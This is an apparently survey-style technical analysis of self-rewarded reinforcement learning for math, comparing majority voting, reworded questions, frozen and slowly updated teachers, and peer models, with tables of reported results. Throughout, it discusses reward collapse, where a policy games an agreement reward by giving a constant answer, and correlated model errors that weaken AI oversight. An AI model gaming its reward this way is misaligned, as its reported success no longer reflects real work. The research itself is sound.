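A rewrite that changes the answer produces a label for the wrong question. Wang and colleagues tested for this by giving 200 problems and their rewrites to GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-4o scored 98.4% on the originals and Claude 99.2%, but both scored about 11 points lower on the rewrites, and each model gave matching answers to only about 89% of the pairs. Because these models solved nearly all of the originals, most of the mismatches probably come from rewrites that changed the problem or made it harder to understand, although Wang and colleagues take the results as evidence that the rewrites keep their meaning. Their rewriter's instructions were also looser than Qwen3-32B's, allowing it to add irrelevant details or move the problem into another field.

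Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the rewriter. Qwen3-32B produced usable rewrites for 7,498 of the 7,500 MATH questions and Qwen3-8B for 7,477, but Qwen3-1.7B did so for only 2,060, or 27%. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each set.

| Rewriter | Usable rewrites | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.97% | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.69% | 79.2% | 92.7% | 51.5% |
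| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.47% | 78.2% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

The paper attributes most of the drop with the smallest rewriter to the loss of training data. That is plausible, but the remaining rewrites may also have been worse. Training on 2,060 of Qwen3-32B's rewrites would have separated the two effects.

*Self-Harmony* offers some support for the data explanation. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on questions where the initial majority answer was already correct, using rewriters with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on those questions rose from 84.0% to 96.5% with the smallest rewriter and to 98.4% with the largest. Poor rewrites evidently did little harm there, although the policy could usually solve these questions.

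### Why did training collapse on DAPO-14k?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the DAPO-14k rewrites were too similar to the originals. They used a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to score how much the rewriting had changed each question.

| Increase after rewriting | MATH | DAPO-14k |
|---|---|---|
| Richness of background | 4.91% | 4.65% |
| Complexity of vocabulary | 4.79% | 1.95% |
| Complexity of sentences | 9.05% | 4.19% |

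If two versions of a question are nearly identical, the policy will tend to make the same mistakes on both, and crossing the labels will change little. But these scores measure how much more elaborate the questions became, and a rewrite can differ greatly without being more elaborate. The change in background, which includes the new real-world setting, was almost the same in both sets. Zhang and colleagues also did not test whether training on more varied rewrites of DAPO-14k would prevent the collapse.

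*Self-Harmony* gives the policy a higher reward for rewrites that change its distribution of answers. When Wang and colleagues removed this incentive, accuracy on MATH500 fell by 0.3 points for one model and 0.9 for another. More varied rewrites may therefore help a little, but these results don't show that a lack of variety causes collapse.

A simpler explanation is that one policy produces both the answers and the labels they are checked against, so an update that makes 0 a more likely answer to every question also shifts the labels toward 0. This explains why Co-rewarding-I can collapse, but one policy also produced both on MATH, where Co-rewarding-I stayed stable. Something else must explain the difference between the two training sets.

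The number of questions is one possible explanation, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* shows that difficulty is another. When a small Qwen model trained by plain majority voting on the hard problems of AIME 2025, its labels were almost all wrong from the start. Its rollouts then began to agree almost completely, and its accuracy fell to zero. A reworded question can expose a mistake only if the policy does better on one version than on the other, which is less likely when the problem is too hard for it in any wording.

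Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, connects both factors in a mathematical model of majority voting. Each question has two possible answers, and the policy's preference between them is

z_i = u_i + λv

where u_i belongs to question i alone, v is a bias shared by all questions and λ is the strength of its influence. With N questions, each u_i receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v receives some from every question. A small shared bias grows as long as the policy is undecided on most questions, and it stops growing once the policy has become confident on them. More questions make each one slower to settle, which gives the bias more time. Collapse occurs above a critical number of questions, approximately

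N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)])

Here δ is the initial size of the shared bias and a is the policy's initial confidence. F(a) is the speed at which a single question moves towards its majority answer at that confidence, and F* is the maximum speed. An uncertain policy starts with a low F(a), which lowers N_c, so it collapses with fewer questions. In experiments with a small Transformer, Ding prevented collapse completely by removing the shared direction, and the collapse returned when Ding restored that direction.

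DAPO-14k has nearly twice as many questions as MATH, and if the policy is also less certain of its answers to them, both make collapse more likely. In this model, rewording can only correct for differences between the u terms of a question's two versions. The shared bias remains because v affects both versions. The runs on DAPO-14k also lasted at least 80 steps longer than those on MATH, so Co-rewarding-I might have collapsed on MATH with more training. Training on a random 7,500 of the DAPO questions for the same number of steps would show how much the number of questions matters.

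The DAPO-14k failure may not have been reward collapse. The reward would have risen towards 1 if the policy had settled on a constant answer, or fallen towards 0 if it had become certain of different answers to the two versions of a question, but the published reward curves for DAPO-14k leave out Co-rewarding-I. Zhang and colleagues show a collapsed majority-voting model that boxes 0 after correctly deriving 142, but no answer from the collapsed Co-rewarding-I model. Their example from Co-rewarding-I is a correct solution to the same problem.

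The best evidence that the source of the labels matters is another run on DAPO-14k. In that run, a slowly updated copy of the policy labeled the original questions, with no rewording. Training stayed stable even though there were just as many questions, they were just as hard, and the drift penalty was only a fifth as strong as in Co-rewarding-I.

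## What changes when the check comes from an older copy of the model?

The stable run on DAPO-14k took its pseudo-labels from a copy of the policy that changed more slowly than the policy itself. The extreme version is a *frozen teacher*, an earlier copy that supplies the pseudo-labels and never changes.

### A teacher that never changes

With a frozen teacher, the average reward on a question x is

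R(x) = π(t(x) | x)

where t(x) is the teacher's majority answer. Unlike the label under self-agreement, t(x) stays the same throughout training, so the policy earns full reward only by giving the teacher's answer to every question. Of the 10^150 ways to give one fixed answer to each of 50 questions, exactly one does this.

If the policy alone drifts towards a constant answer, it now loses reward as it drifts. The policy and the teacher also cannot drift there together, because the teacher is an older copy of the model that stays fixed.

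The drawback is that a frozen teacher's labels don't improve as the policy learns. On the training questions, a policy can at best reproduce the starting model's majority votes, including the wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k with a frozen teacher, about 25% of the pseudo-labels were correct, and that share barely changed during the run. A policy can still learn from such labels.

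Shafayat and colleagues tested an even simpler version, in which the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B voted on each question and the model was then trained on the stored winning answers. Training was much more stable than with SRT's changing labels, and accuracy was comparable. They concluded that updating the labels during training may bring little benefit and can add to the instability.

The stored list contained all the starting model's mistakes, yet training stayed stable. This is good evidence that wrong labels cause collapse only when they can change along with the policy.

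### A teacher that follows slowly

Co-rewarding-II, the second method in *Co-rewarding*, tries to keep the stability and let the labels improve. It uses a *slowly updated teacher*, a copy whose weights are a moving average of the policy's past weights. For each question, the teacher produces eight rollouts and their majority answer becomes the pseudo-label. The policy produces eight rollouts of its own, and GRPO scores them against that label. The trainer also updates the teacher at each step:

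teacher ← α · teacher + (1 − α) · policy

The number α sets how much of the old teacher remains. If a weight is 0.50 in the teacher and 0.60 in the policy, an α of 0.99 moves the teacher's weight to 0.501.

Co-rewarding-II doesn't need an additional model in memory, because its teacher is the reference copy that GRPO already keeps to measure how far the policy has drifted. But it needs twice as many rollouts per question as plain majority voting. The drift penalty now measures the distance from a moving teacher, so it no longer holds the policy near the starting model.

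Zhang and colleagues raise α from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so that the teacher picks up the policy's early gains and then settles down. Their published formula is

α_k = 1 − ½ · (0.9999 − 0.99) · (1 + cos(πk/K))

where k is the current step and K the total number of steps. As printed, it starts at 0.9901 and ends at exactly 1, which would freeze the teacher at the last step. Replacing the leading 1 with 0.9999 gives the range they describe. Over a few hundred steps the two versions differ very little.

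Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) make a similar compromise in *RLP*, a method for an earlier stage of training. They reward a model for writing a short thought that helps it predict the next token of an ordinary text. The reward compares the model's prediction with that of a moving-average copy (α = 0.999) that doesn't see the thought. They argue that a frozen copy would fall too far behind the model, while a copy with no lag would push the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies. But the reward also depends on the real next token, which the model cannot change, so their results don't show whether a lagging copy would prevent collapse on its own.

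### How much does the delay protect?

After n steps at a constant α, the share of old weights left in the teacher is α^n. This share halves every ln(½)/ln(α) steps, or about 69 steps at α = 0.99 and about 6,900 at α = 0.9999. The published schedule falls between the two. The table shows the result for a 300-step run, assuming one teacher update per step.

| Teacher | Starting weights left after 300 steps | Replaced in the last 100 steps |
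|---|---|---|
| α = 0.99 throughout | 5% | 63% |
| Published schedule | 23% | 8% |
| α = 0.9999 throughout | 97% | 1% |
| Frozen | 100% | 0% |

Under the published schedule, the first 100 steps replace about 60% of the teacher's weights, the next 100 about 39% and the last 100 about 8%. If the policy suddenly collapsed at step 200, about 92% of the teacher's weights at step 300 would still come from before the collapse. These percentages describe weights, not answers, so the teacher could give the collapsed answer more or less than 8% of the time.

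The delay also filters out brief disturbances. Suppose a few unlucky updates make the answer 0 more common on many questions. At α = 0.99, a ten-step shift in the policy moves the teacher only about 10% of the way toward the shifted policy. During those steps, most of the extra zeros don't match the teacher's labels, so GRPO makes them less likely again.

This protection is weakest early in training, when the teacher changes fastest. Between steps 50 and 150 of a 300-step run, the schedule replaces about half of the teacher. A policy that started to collapse then would influence its own labels much more than one that collapsed near the end.

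### A sound teacher cannot revive a collapsed policy

Suppose the teacher correctly answers 12 to the primes question, while seven of the policy's eight rollouts answer 0 and one answers 12. The correct rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, and each rollout that answers 0 gets −0.38. Under self-agreement, the signs were reversed. A teacher that answers correctly can therefore help a nearly collapsed policy recover, as long as the policy still sometimes gives the teacher's answer.

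If all eight rollouts answer 0, none matches the label and the question produces no update. A policy that answers 12 in 1% of its rollouts has about an 8% chance of producing at least one 12 in a group of eight. If it answers 12 in 0.1% of its rollouts, the chance is below 1%.

Once the policy has collapsed completely, only the drift penalty is left, and its coefficient of 0.001 is no higher than in the SRT run. The teacher's weights keep moving toward those of the collapsed policy. If the teacher eventually answers 0 too, the rewards rise from 0 to 1, and the policy and teacher have reached a joint fixed point. A slowly updated teacher therefore has to correct the policy while the policy still produces other answers.

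### Did it work?

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy stayed stable with the slowly updated teacher on both MATH and DAPO-14k, and neither of the two signs of reward collapse appeared. On DAPO-14k, the reward under plain majority voting quickly reached its maximum, while the reward under Co-rewarding-II rose gradually, much as it did in training with an answer key.

The three kinds of check differ most clearly in the accuracy of their pseudo-labels. On DAPO-14k, accuracy rose steadily with the slowly updated teacher and stayed almost flat with the frozen one. Under majority voting, it improved briefly and then fell to nearly zero. The policy's progress led to lasting improvement in the labels only with the slowly updated teacher.

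Test scores show a similar pattern. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

| Model and training set | Majority voting | Frozen teacher | Slowly updated teacher | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 79.8% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 82.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 46.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO-14k | 78.6% | 78.0% | 80.6% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO-14k | 42.8% | 45.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% |

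The frozen teacher scored within a point of majority voting in three of the four rows, which fits Shafayat and colleagues' result with stored labels. The slowly updated teacher beat the frozen one in all four. For Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-14k, the 2.6-point gap is only 13 problems and could by itself be chance. But on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, the same model scored 94.0% with the updated teacher and 88.4% with the frozen one, a gap of 74 problems. Across the two models, two training sets and four mathematics benchmarks, updating the teacher gave a higher score in 15 of 16 comparisons and the same score in the other.

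Freezing the teacher also fixes the reference point of the drift penalty, which might hold the policy back. The penalty's coefficient is only 0.001, so this effect is probably small, and the flat label accuracy is a more likely reason for the lower scores.

On MATH, where rewording was also stable, the slowly updated teacher had no advantage over it. Co-rewarding-II scored slightly below Co-rewarding-I on MATH500 for all six models. It preserved more variety on the AMC problems, solving 88% of them at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 73% for Co-rewarding-I, but its average accuracy was about four points lower.

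### Combining the teacher with reworded questions

Co-rewarding-III uses both changes. The slowly updated teacher answers the original question and the rewrite, and the trainer uses the teacher's label for each one to score the policy's answers to the other. This takes 32 rollouts per pair of questions, half from the policy and half from the teacher.

Comparing the combined method, Co-rewarding-III, with Co-rewarding-I helps separate the effect of rewording from the effect of the label's source. Both use the same rewriter and the same crossing, but Co-rewarding-I takes its labels from the current policy, while Co-rewarding-III takes them from the slowly updated teacher. On DAPO-14k, Co-rewarding-III scored higher for all three models on all four mathematics benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy was 73.8% with Co-rewarding-I and 79.2% with Co-rewarding-III on MATH500, and 75.9% and 90.5%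 on GSM8K. The drift penalty also differed, but it was weaker in Co-rewarding-III, which if anything should have made collapse more likely.

Adding rewrites to the slowly updated teacher made less difference. On DAPO-14k, Co-rewarding-III beat Co-rewarding-II in seven of the same 12 comparisons and lost in five, including all three on GSM8K. The source of the labels therefore seems to matter more than the rewrites, at least on this training set.

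### A rerun with other models

In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) reran Co-rewarding-II as a baseline for their own method, in which separate models label each other's questions. They trained four models on the harder MATH questions for two passes, with 12 rollouts per question, and tested them on seven benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | Untrained | Majority voting | Slowly updated teacher |
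|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7% | 43.1% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7% | 46.1% | 46.6% |

Co-rewarding-II, which uses a slowly updated teacher, did worse than majority voting on the two smaller models and slightly better on the two larger ones. Part of this is due to one coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench, where Co-rewarding-II scored 11.0% with Qwen2.5-3B and 15.4% with Qwen2.5-7B, below both untrained models. Without that benchmark, it would trail majority voting by about 1.3 points instead of 1.7 on Qwen2.5-3B, and lead by 2.5 points instead of 0.9 on Qwen2.5-7B. On the three mathematics benchmarks alone, though, majority voting had the higher average for every model except Qwen2.5-7B.

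These averages are weak evidence about collapse, because the majority-voting scores don't seem to reflect it. Yang and colleagues report that majority voting collapsed late in training on Qwen2.5-7B and ended about 22 points behind their method on MATH500. Yet their main results list majority voting at 74.4% on that benchmark, against 76.4% for a version of their method. The 74.4% probably comes from a checkpoint saved before the collapse. Yang and colleagues describe self-rewarding baselines in general as unstable, but the failures they discuss involve majority voting and two confidence-based rewards, not the slowly updated teacher.

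The rerun weakens the claim that a slowly updated teacher produces better models. If a trainer stops majority-vote training at the right moment, the model can be just as accurate with half as many rollouts, but finding that moment takes some questions with known answers. The main advantage of the slowly updated teacher is that it makes collapse less likely when a trainer has no labels.

### Does the teacher prevent collapse or only delay it?

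A slowly updated teacher still follows the policy. If the policy moves towards a constant answer and stays there, the teacher will eventually produce that answer too.

A simplified calculation supports the objection. Let s be the policy's bias towards answering 0 on every question, and t the teacher's. Labels of 0 raise the policy's bias, other labels lower it, and the teacher closes a fraction 1 − α of the gap at each step:

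change in s = a·t − b·s

change in t = (1 − α)·(s − t)

Under self-agreement, t always equals s, so a small bias grows whenever a is larger than b. A slowly updated teacher changes how fast the bias grows but not the condition for growth. With illustrative values of a = 0.02 and b = 0.01, the bias doubles about every 70 steps under self-agreement, every 170 steps with α = 0.99 and every 7,100 steps with α = 0.9999. With a frozen teacher, t is constant, and for the same values of a and b the policy's bias levels off at twice the teacher's.

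In these equations, a slowly updated teacher delays collapse and a frozen one prevents it, but a long enough delay can effectively prevent it too. In Ding's model of majority voting, a shared bias grows only while the policy is undecided on most questions. A slowly updated teacher slows that growth, while the policy still learns its answers to individual questions at close to the normal speed. The policy may therefore settle on its answers before the bias becomes large, after which the bias has little left to make it grow. This works best for a limited set of questions.

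The published runs are too short to show whether a slowly updated teacher prevents collapse or only delays it. Zhang and colleagues trained for only about three passes through either training set. Majority voting collapsed within that time under otherwise similar settings, so the teacher clearly kept training stable for longer. But with the most stable settings that He and colleagues found, even plain majority voting lasted for about 1,000 steps. If their claim that collapse always comes also applies to slowly updated teachers, 300 stable steps would not contradict it.

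The schedule makes it even harder to extrapolate from these runs, because it stretches with the length of training. At the end of a 300-step run, the starting weights still make up 23% of the teacher. In a 3,000-step run with the same start and end values for α, they would make up less than a millionth of it. The last third of training replaces 8% of the teacher in the short run and would replace 57% in the long one. Copying the published settings into a run ten times as long would therefore make the teacher follow the policy much more closely over the course of training.

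To test whether the teacher only delays collapse, one could train for several thousand steps at different constant values of α and track how often the teacher's labels are the same number. If it only delays collapse, the labels should still converge on one answer, but more slowly as α gets closer to 1. If it prevents collapse, they should stay varied however long training continues. Freezing the teacher partway through would be another useful condition, since it would keep the improvement in the labels up to that point and stop the policy from changing them further.

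## What changes when a separately trained model supplies the check?

A slowly updated teacher eventually takes on whatever the policy has learned. A *peer model* has its own weights, so updating the policy doesn't change them. In Co-RL, Yang and colleagues train two or more peer models side by side and use each one's majority answers to score another.

### Two models that mark each other

Two models, A and B, each produce a group of rollouts on every question. The trainer scores A's rollouts against B's majority answer and B's rollouts against A's. It computes all the labels before updating either model, and GRPO then compares each rollout only with others from the same model. The two models share no weights or gradients.

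Scoring with a separately trained model works the same way as when labels cross between two wordings of a question, and it leaves the same number of fully rewarded solutions. But when one policy answers both wordings, a single update can push all its answers towards 0, while doing the same to two models requires updating both networks.

In Co-RL, two models check each other's answers while both keep training, just as Ana and Ben swap sheets and can both keep revising. Co-RL passes the solo test but fails the joint test, because both models still get full reward if they both answer 0 to every question.

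### How the peer steers the update

Yang and colleagues analyse a single question and classify each answer as correct or incorrect. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that a rollout from A and from B, respectively, is correct, and let C be the number of A's K rollouts that are correct.

If B's majority answer is correct, the C correct rollouts among A's K earn 1 and the others earn 0. The standard deviation of these rewards is √(C(K−C))/K, and the GRPO update raises the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p_A/(1−p_A)), by η times this standard deviation, where η is the learning rate. If B's majority answer is wrong, the update lowers the log-odds by the same amount.

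Let V(p_B) be the probability that B's majority is correct. The average direction of A's update is then

φ(p_B) = V(p_B) − (1 − V(p_B)) = 2V(p_B) − 1

which runs from −1 when B's majority is always wrong to +1 when it is always right. Because the two models sample their rollouts independently, the average update is the average direction times the average size. Converting log-odds back to probabilities adds a factor of p(1−p), which gives

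change in p_A = q(p_A) · φ(p_B)

change in p_B = q(p_B) · φ(p_A)

q(p) = η · p(1−p) · E[√(C(K−C))/K]

where E is the average over groups of K rollouts. Since q is positive for any p strictly between 0 and 1, A improves exactly when B's majority is right more often than wrong. A's own accuracy affects only how fast it moves, and it moves very slowly when it is nearly certain of either outcome.

With three rollouts per model, V(p) = 3p² − 2p³ and q(p) = √2 · η · p²(1−p)². Suppose A is correct 90% of the time and B is correct 20% of the time. B's majority answer is then correct 10.4% of the time, so φ(p_B) is −0.792. A's majority answer is correct 97.2% of the time, so φ(p_A) is 0.944. The table gives the resulting rates of change in units of the learning rate.

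| Model | Chance of a correct answer | Change under self-agreement | Change when paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.009 | −0.009 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.022 | +0.034 |

Pairing makes the better model, A, worse at first. But B improves almost four times as fast as A declines, and by the time B reaches 0.5, A has fallen only to about 0.86. From then on, both models' majority answers are usually correct, so both improve.

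### When do both models reach the correct answer?

Under self-agreement, each model's outcome depends on its own starting value of p. According to Proposition 2 in the Co-RL paper, p moves towards 0 if it starts below 1/2 and towards 1 if it starts above 1/2. In the example, A would end up always correct and B always wrong.

Theorem 1 gives the corresponding result for two paired models:

- if p_A + p_B is above 1, both move towards always being correct;
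- if p_A + p_B is below 1, both move towards always being wrong;
- if the sum is exactly 1, both move towards 1/2, a balance that any small disturbance upsets.

The theorem assumes equal learning rates, an odd number of rollouts (at least three), no drift penalty, and no limit on update size. It also describes only the average update, ignoring random variation in individual votes.

When one model starts above 1/2 and the other below, the one further from 1/2 prevails. Its majority is more consistent, so its labels influence the other model more strongly. Its rollouts also disagree less often, so the other model's labels change it more slowly. In the example, A prevails because it starts 0.4 above 1/2, while B starts only 0.3 below.

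Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two models that have opposite strengths. One model starts with a 0.9 probability of answering correctly on half of the questions and 0.2 on the other half, and the other model starts with the reverse. Self-agreement would leave each model correct on half of the questions, while pairing would make both correct on all of them.

Under the same theorem, pairing can also lower accuracy. If the starting values were 0.8 and 0.1, self-agreement would still leave each model correct on half of the questions, but pairing would make both wrong on all of them. If every combination of starting values were equally common, pairing would raise the share of questions on which both models end up correct from a quarter to a half, but it would raise the share on which both end up wrong by the same amount, so average accuracy would not change. Pairing improves accuracy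 only if the correct model tends to be the more certain one when the two disagree.

### What the theorem leaves out

The state where both models are always wrong is as stable as the state where both are always right. If either model starts to produce a few correct answers when both are always wrong, the other's wrong majority answer makes them less likely again. Separate weights therefore make joint error harder to reach from some starting points, but it can still happen.

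Putting all wrong answers in one category makes the theorem too pessimistic in two ways. First, a correct answer can win a vote with much less than half of the rollouts. If 12, the correct answer to the primes question, has a probability of 40% and six wrong answers have 10% each, 12 will usually win. Second, the theorem counts two wrong models as agreeing even if one answers 13 and the other 11. In training, neither would match the other's label, so neither would earn a reward for its mistake.

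The more important omission for reward collapse is that the theorem covers one question at a time. It cannot represent an answer such as 0 becoming more common on thousands of questions at once. The simplified equations used earlier for a teacher's bias can be adapted to show what might happen. Let s_A and s_B be the two models' biases towards answering 0 on every question:

change in s_A = a·s_B − b·s_A

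change in s_B = a·s_A − b·s_B

As before, a measures how strongly labels of 0 raise a model's bias, and b measures how strongly other labels lower it. The average of the two biases grows at the rate a − b, and the gap between them shrinks at the rate a + b. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.01, the gap halves about every 23 steps, while the average doubles about every 70. If only A is biased towards 0 at first, B reduces A's bias partially but becomes biased itself, and then both biases grow together.

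In this calculation, pairing halves the initial bias but doesn't slow its growth, so it only delays the bias by 70 steps. This result assumes that B learns from labels of 0 as readily as A does. In practice, a label of 0 can reward B only on questions where B sometimes answers 0. If the two models tend to produce 0 on different questions, each has less influence on the other's bias. If a fell below b, a shared bias would die out. On this account, adding a second set of weights protects against collapse only when the two models differ enough.

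### Did paired training stay stable?

Yang and colleagues took the four models from their rerun of Co-rewarding-II and trained them in two pairs, each with one Qwen and one Llama model of similar size. Paired training stayed stable for all four models. Under majority voting, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed late in training and ended about 22 points behind its paired counterpart on MATH500. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined steadily under majority voting and ended about as far behind. The two smaller models did not collapse under majority voting, but they trailed their paired versions for most of the run.

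The pseudo-labels followed the same pattern. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on its own majority answers, the share of correct labels fell during training, whereas labels from a peer stayed accurate. Rewards still varied more under majority voting than under two confidence-based methods in the same comparison. Some rollouts evidently still disagreed, so the decline may not have been a complete collapse, in which every rollout gives one constant answer.

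A similar difference appeared with models that answer questions about images. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B trained together, their accuracy kept improving and the labels they exchanged became more accurate. Their majority answers still differed on many questions, so the pair had not reached a joint fixed point. With majority voting, accuracy peaked and then declined. On four image benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 51.9% before training, 54.4% after paired training and 48.0% after majority voting.

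Pairing also requires training two models, so Yang and colleagues ran a comparison with equal budgets. They trained the same two models separately with majority voting and gave every system eight rollouts per test question. The table shows each system's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Majority voting | Paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.6% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 49.8% | 59.9% |
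| Both 3B models voting together | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.5% | 63.6% |
| The 7B and 8B models voting together | 69.7% | 72.3% |

Paired training did better in every row, so the extra computation doesn't explain its advantage. But the ten-point gain for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is probably inflated. Most of it comes from GSM8K, where the majority-voting model scored 65.7% in this comparison and 77.9% in the main results. A vote over eight rollouts should raise accuracy, so something other than the training method probably lowered that score. The other three models gained between 0.3 and 3.1 points.

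### Does more disagreement help?

Yang and colleagues tested three kinds of model pair. The most similar pair was two copies of one model, trained separately from identical weights. The second pair combined models from different families. The most varied pair also combined models from different families, but one of them received questions that DeepSeek-R1 had reworded. The table shows how often the two majority answers matched at the end of training, averaged over the four models.

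| Pair | Final agreement |
|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 79.8% |
| Different families | 68.4% |
| Different families, one with reworded questions | 60.4% |

Average accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose with each step, from 47.9% for majority voting to 49.8% for the most varied pairs. Across the twelve runs (four models, each in three kinds of pair), the correlation between lower agreement and larger gains over majority voting was 0.88.

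The correlation is strong, but it doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement. Each model contributes only three runs, and the changes that lowered agreement also gave the model a partner with different knowledge or added new question texts. Agreement also falls when one partner is weaker. After the most varied training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.4% on MATH500 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 55.6%, so they must have disagreed on at least a fifth of the problems. A better test would pair a model with several equally accurate partners whose mistakes overlap with its own to different degrees.

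### Do different models make different mistakes?

A separately trained model helps only if the two models don't usually give the same wrong answer. Before any reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues gave several pairs of models 500 MATH problems and took one response from each model. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is most relevant to an agreement reward and can be calculated from the two before it.

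| Partner of Qwen2.5-7B | Exactly one correct | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Same answer when both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, sampled again | 19.0% | 25.4% | 5.2% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.2% | 30.2% | 3.8% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.4% | 28.6% | 1.8% | 6% |

The Llama model and Qwen2.5-7B failed on 143 of the same problems, but they gave the same wrong answer to only nine of them. A check by the Llama model would therefore reject most of Qwen2.5-7B's mistakes on these problems, even though the Llama model couldn't solve the problems itself.

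Other measurements show much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one collection with four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another collection, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a rate of 87% on legal questions and attributes many of the errors to an attractive wrong option.

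Part of the difference comes from the answer format, since a multiple-choice question has fewer possible wrong answers than a calculation. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested four large models from different developers on several benchmarks. All four gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of the problems in MATH500, but on 14.3% of the questions in a ten-option test of general knowledge. The rate was 4.0% on harder olympiad mathematics, so models can still share mistakes when answers are free-form.

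Models can all fail on the same question without giving the same wrong answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models and found 17 MATH500 problems out of 330 that every model got wrong. The true number of shared failures may be lower, because Chen's best model scored only 83.6%, while the four models in Liu's study reached 95.6% by voting. Chen also asked 79 science questions with and without answer options. There were ten questions that every model got wrong without options, and essentially none with them. Open questions can thus produce more shared failures and still give an agreement reward fewer wrong answers to reinforce.

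### Why separate weights can share errors

Developers train their models separately, but often on similar data and with similar methods. In Liu's study, the models' shared mistakes in science came from conventions they all applied, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another. A second model that learned the same convention cannot correct the first model's mistake.

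Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture make more similar errors, but models from different companies can also make similar errors. Among the questions that both got wrong, one Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced a connection between the models.

Similarity also tends to increase with ability. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this across 130 models with

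κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. The correction matters because two accurate models agree often simply by both being right. Even so, κ was higher among more capable models, including those from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points the same way for models that judge which of two responses is better. There, the mean error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers, 0.40 among Google's Gemini models and only 0.07 between leading and open-weight models.

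Such correlations limit what a larger group of peers can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.39. The equivalent number of independent votes among k models is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which gives about 2.2 votes for the nine models and 1.4 for a pair. Sampling one model repeatedly adds even less. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports a median correlation of 1.00 between the underlying tendencies to err of repeated samples from the same model.

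Choosing a peer from another family may also matter less than choosing an accurate one. For true-or-false claims, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

e₁e₂ + ρ · √(e₁(1−e₁) · e₂(1−e₂))

where e₁ and e₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims. If both rates are 20%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint error from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

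Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read each model's verdicts from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. True-or-false claims are the hardest case for a peer, because two wrong verdicts on the same claim always match.

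For mathematics with free-form answers, the evidence favours peers from different families. But these studies measured the mistakes models made while attempting individual questions. Reward collapse depends more on whether two models default to the same number when they cannot solve a problem. The collapsed models described earlier ended up answering 0 or 1, and two unrelated models could easily both default to such common answers.

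### Should the peer keep learning?

A peer can also stay fixed, which prevents the two models from drifting together towards a constant answer. Yang and colleagues tested this by using Qwen2.5-3B as a fixed teacher for Qwen2.5-7B. The table compares the 7B model's average accuracy on the seven benchmarks when its labels come from this teacher and from other sources.

| Source of labels for Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy |
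|---|---|
| No training | 50.4% |
| Its own majority answers | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fixed | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained jointly | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained jointly | 58.2% |
| Answer key | 57.9% |

The fixed teacher averaged only 42.1% on these benchmarks, yet its labels raised the larger model's accuracy by more than five points. A possible reason is that a weak teacher can pass on knowledge that a stronger student lacks. When Goel and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on smaller models' labels, the larger model gained more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. The correlation between the two models' similarity and the gain was −0.85, though it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers accounted for the difference in accuracy.

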